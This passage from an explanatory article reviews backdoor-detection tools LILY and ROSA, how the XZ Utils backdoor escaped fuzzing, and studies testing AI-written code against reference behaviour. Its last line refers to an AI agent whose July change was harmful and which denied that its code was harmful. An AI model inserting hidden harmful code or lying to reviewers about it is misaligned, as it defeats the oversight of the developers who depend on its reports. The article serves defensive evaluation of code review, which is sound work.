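LILY also can't check code that the fuzzer never runs. Kokkonis and colleagues found that, across 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer ran only about 32% of the changed lines on average. The 90% detection rate applies to backdoors the fuzzer could reach, since it reached all 13 in the test at least once. If a backdoor were equally likely to be in any changed line, and LILY caught 90% of those the fuzzer reached, it would catch only about 29% overall. This rough estimate may be too low for a well-maintained project, since the researchers report that coverage was typically almost complete when they used modern harnesses.

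Some harm involves no unusual system calls. Braz and colleagues' holiday program, for example, would presumably read and write the same database for an employee who entered a negative number of days as for anyone else. LILY would have nothing to flag, although the program would pay out money it shouldn't.

The harmful line in the document importer causes a similar problem. The importer writes files whether the archive is ordinary or specially prepared. The difference is where the files go, which LILY doesn't record. LILY might still raise an alarm when the importer is first added, because unpacking archives is new to the website. But the feature the developer asked for would trigger that alarm, so it would be just as likely if the importer were harmless.

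LILY is better suited to a change like the July pull request. A bug fix that also started running new commands would stand out if the fuzzer ran that part of the code.

The XZ Utils backdoor is missing from the evaluation, although the paper mentions it as one of the attacks that make such a tool necessary. The backdoor responded only to someone with a secret cryptographic key, which a fuzzer can't guess in any reasonable time. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that code a fuzzer can't reach leaves a visible gap in the project's coverage reports, which could attract attention, and suggest that this may be why the attackers disabled XZ's automatic fuzzing. They don't claim that LILY would have caught the backdoor. Their argument is plausible for a project where the fuzzer normally reaches nearly everything, but one more gap would hardly be noticeable where it reaches a third of the changed lines.

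The paper also discusses five ways an attacker might try to evade LILY, and countermeasures to them.

### ROSA, the earlier tool

For backdoors that are already in a program, Kokkonis and colleagues recommend a separate check with their earlier tool, *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025). They designed it for programs that come without source code or a trustworthy previous version, such as the software inside a router.

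ROSA has no old version of the program to compare with, so it compares how the same program behaves on different inputs. It first fuzzes the program for one minute and stores the inputs the fuzzer keeps. The fuzzer is unlikely to trigger a well-hidden backdoor in that time. ROSA then fuzzes the program for hours and matches each new input with the stored input that took the most similar path through the code. If the two inputs produce different types of system call, ROSA reports the new input.

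The paper's example is sudo, a tool that runs a command as another user after checking a password. Every wrong password should lead to an error message. If the fuzzer finds a wrong password that makes sudo run the command instead, the system calls will differ from those for other wrong passwords.

A longer first run collects more of the program's legitimate behaviour, which reduces false alarms, but it also gives the fuzzer more time to trigger the backdoor and record it as normal. With the one-minute setting, this happened in 5.6% of runs, though it never prevented ROSA from finding the backdoor.

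| | ROSA | LILY |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Inputs to one version | The new version with the old one |
| Length of a run | 8 hours | 10 minutes |
| Backdoors in the test | 17 | 13 |
| Runs that found the backdoor | 87% | 90% (commits), 83% (releases) |
| What a person has to check | About 7 inputs | A few lines of code, if there is an alarm |
| Backdoors already in the program | Can find them | Can't find them |

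The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because LILY's test left out four router programs whose source code isn't public. LILY also had a speed advantage, because a fuzzer with access to the source code can try two to ten times as many inputs per second as one that has to emulate the compiled program.

ROSA's successful runs took an average of an hour and a half to find the backdoor. In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never triggered the backdoor. Whenever the fuzzer did trigger it, ROSA recognised the behaviour as suspicious, so the failures came from the inputs rather than the comparison. ROSA missed one router's backdoor in all ten runs with standard sample inputs, but found it in seven out of ten when the researchers supplied samples aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses.

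Checking an input that ROSA reported took about two minutes, so the seven from a single audit would take about 14 minutes. That is far less work than STRINGER required. This older tool left an average of 308 pieces of text for a person to inspect and found only 4 of the 17 backdoors. But a project that ran ROSA on 20 merged changes a day would need more than four and a half hours a day to check its reports, nearly all of which would be false alarms.

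### Changes written by AI

Nobody appears to have published a test of LILY on changes written by an AI agent. Its method doesn't depend on who wrote the code, so there is no obvious reason it should fail on an agent's small bug fix. The comparison is less useful when an agent delivers a whole feature, like the importer, at once.

Researchers have compared the behaviour of AI-written code with a reference to find accidental errors. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to make existing programs faster or simpler without changing what they do. They ran each original and its rewritten version on at least 1,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewritten programs gave a different result from the original on at least one input. About a fifth of these programs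 had passed the existing tests.

The models are old by now (the best known is GPT-4o) and the programs were short exercises, so the error rates are weak evidence about current agents. The method is more interesting, because a rewrite is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so any difference is a mistake. That doesn't hold for most of the work people give to agents, which is meant to change what the program does.

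For a bug fix, the best reference would be a correct fix by somebody else. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compares AI-written fixes with the ones developers had already made for the same problems. Of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fixes. The researchers examined 77 of these and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. The rest were either acceptable or impossible to judge with certainty, often because the original request was vague. So even with a good reference, a difference in behaviour often isn't enough to tell whether the code is wrong.

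*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes tests that pass on the old version of Meta's code and fail on the new one. One variant first works out what the change is for and how it might go wrong. Other software then discards the failures that look harmless. In six weeks, the team sent engineers 41 messages asking whether they had intended a particular change in behaviour. Eight of the messages were about real bugs, four of which would have led to serious failures.

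These tests check results as well as crashes, so they could in principle catch an error like the negative number of holidays, which LILY could not catch. Four out of five messages were false alarms, but engineers said dismissing one took only a few minutes. The team doesn't know how many bugs the system missed.

Asking whether a change was intentional works when an honest programmer has made a mistake. It would not have worked on the agent in July, which denied that its code was harmful.
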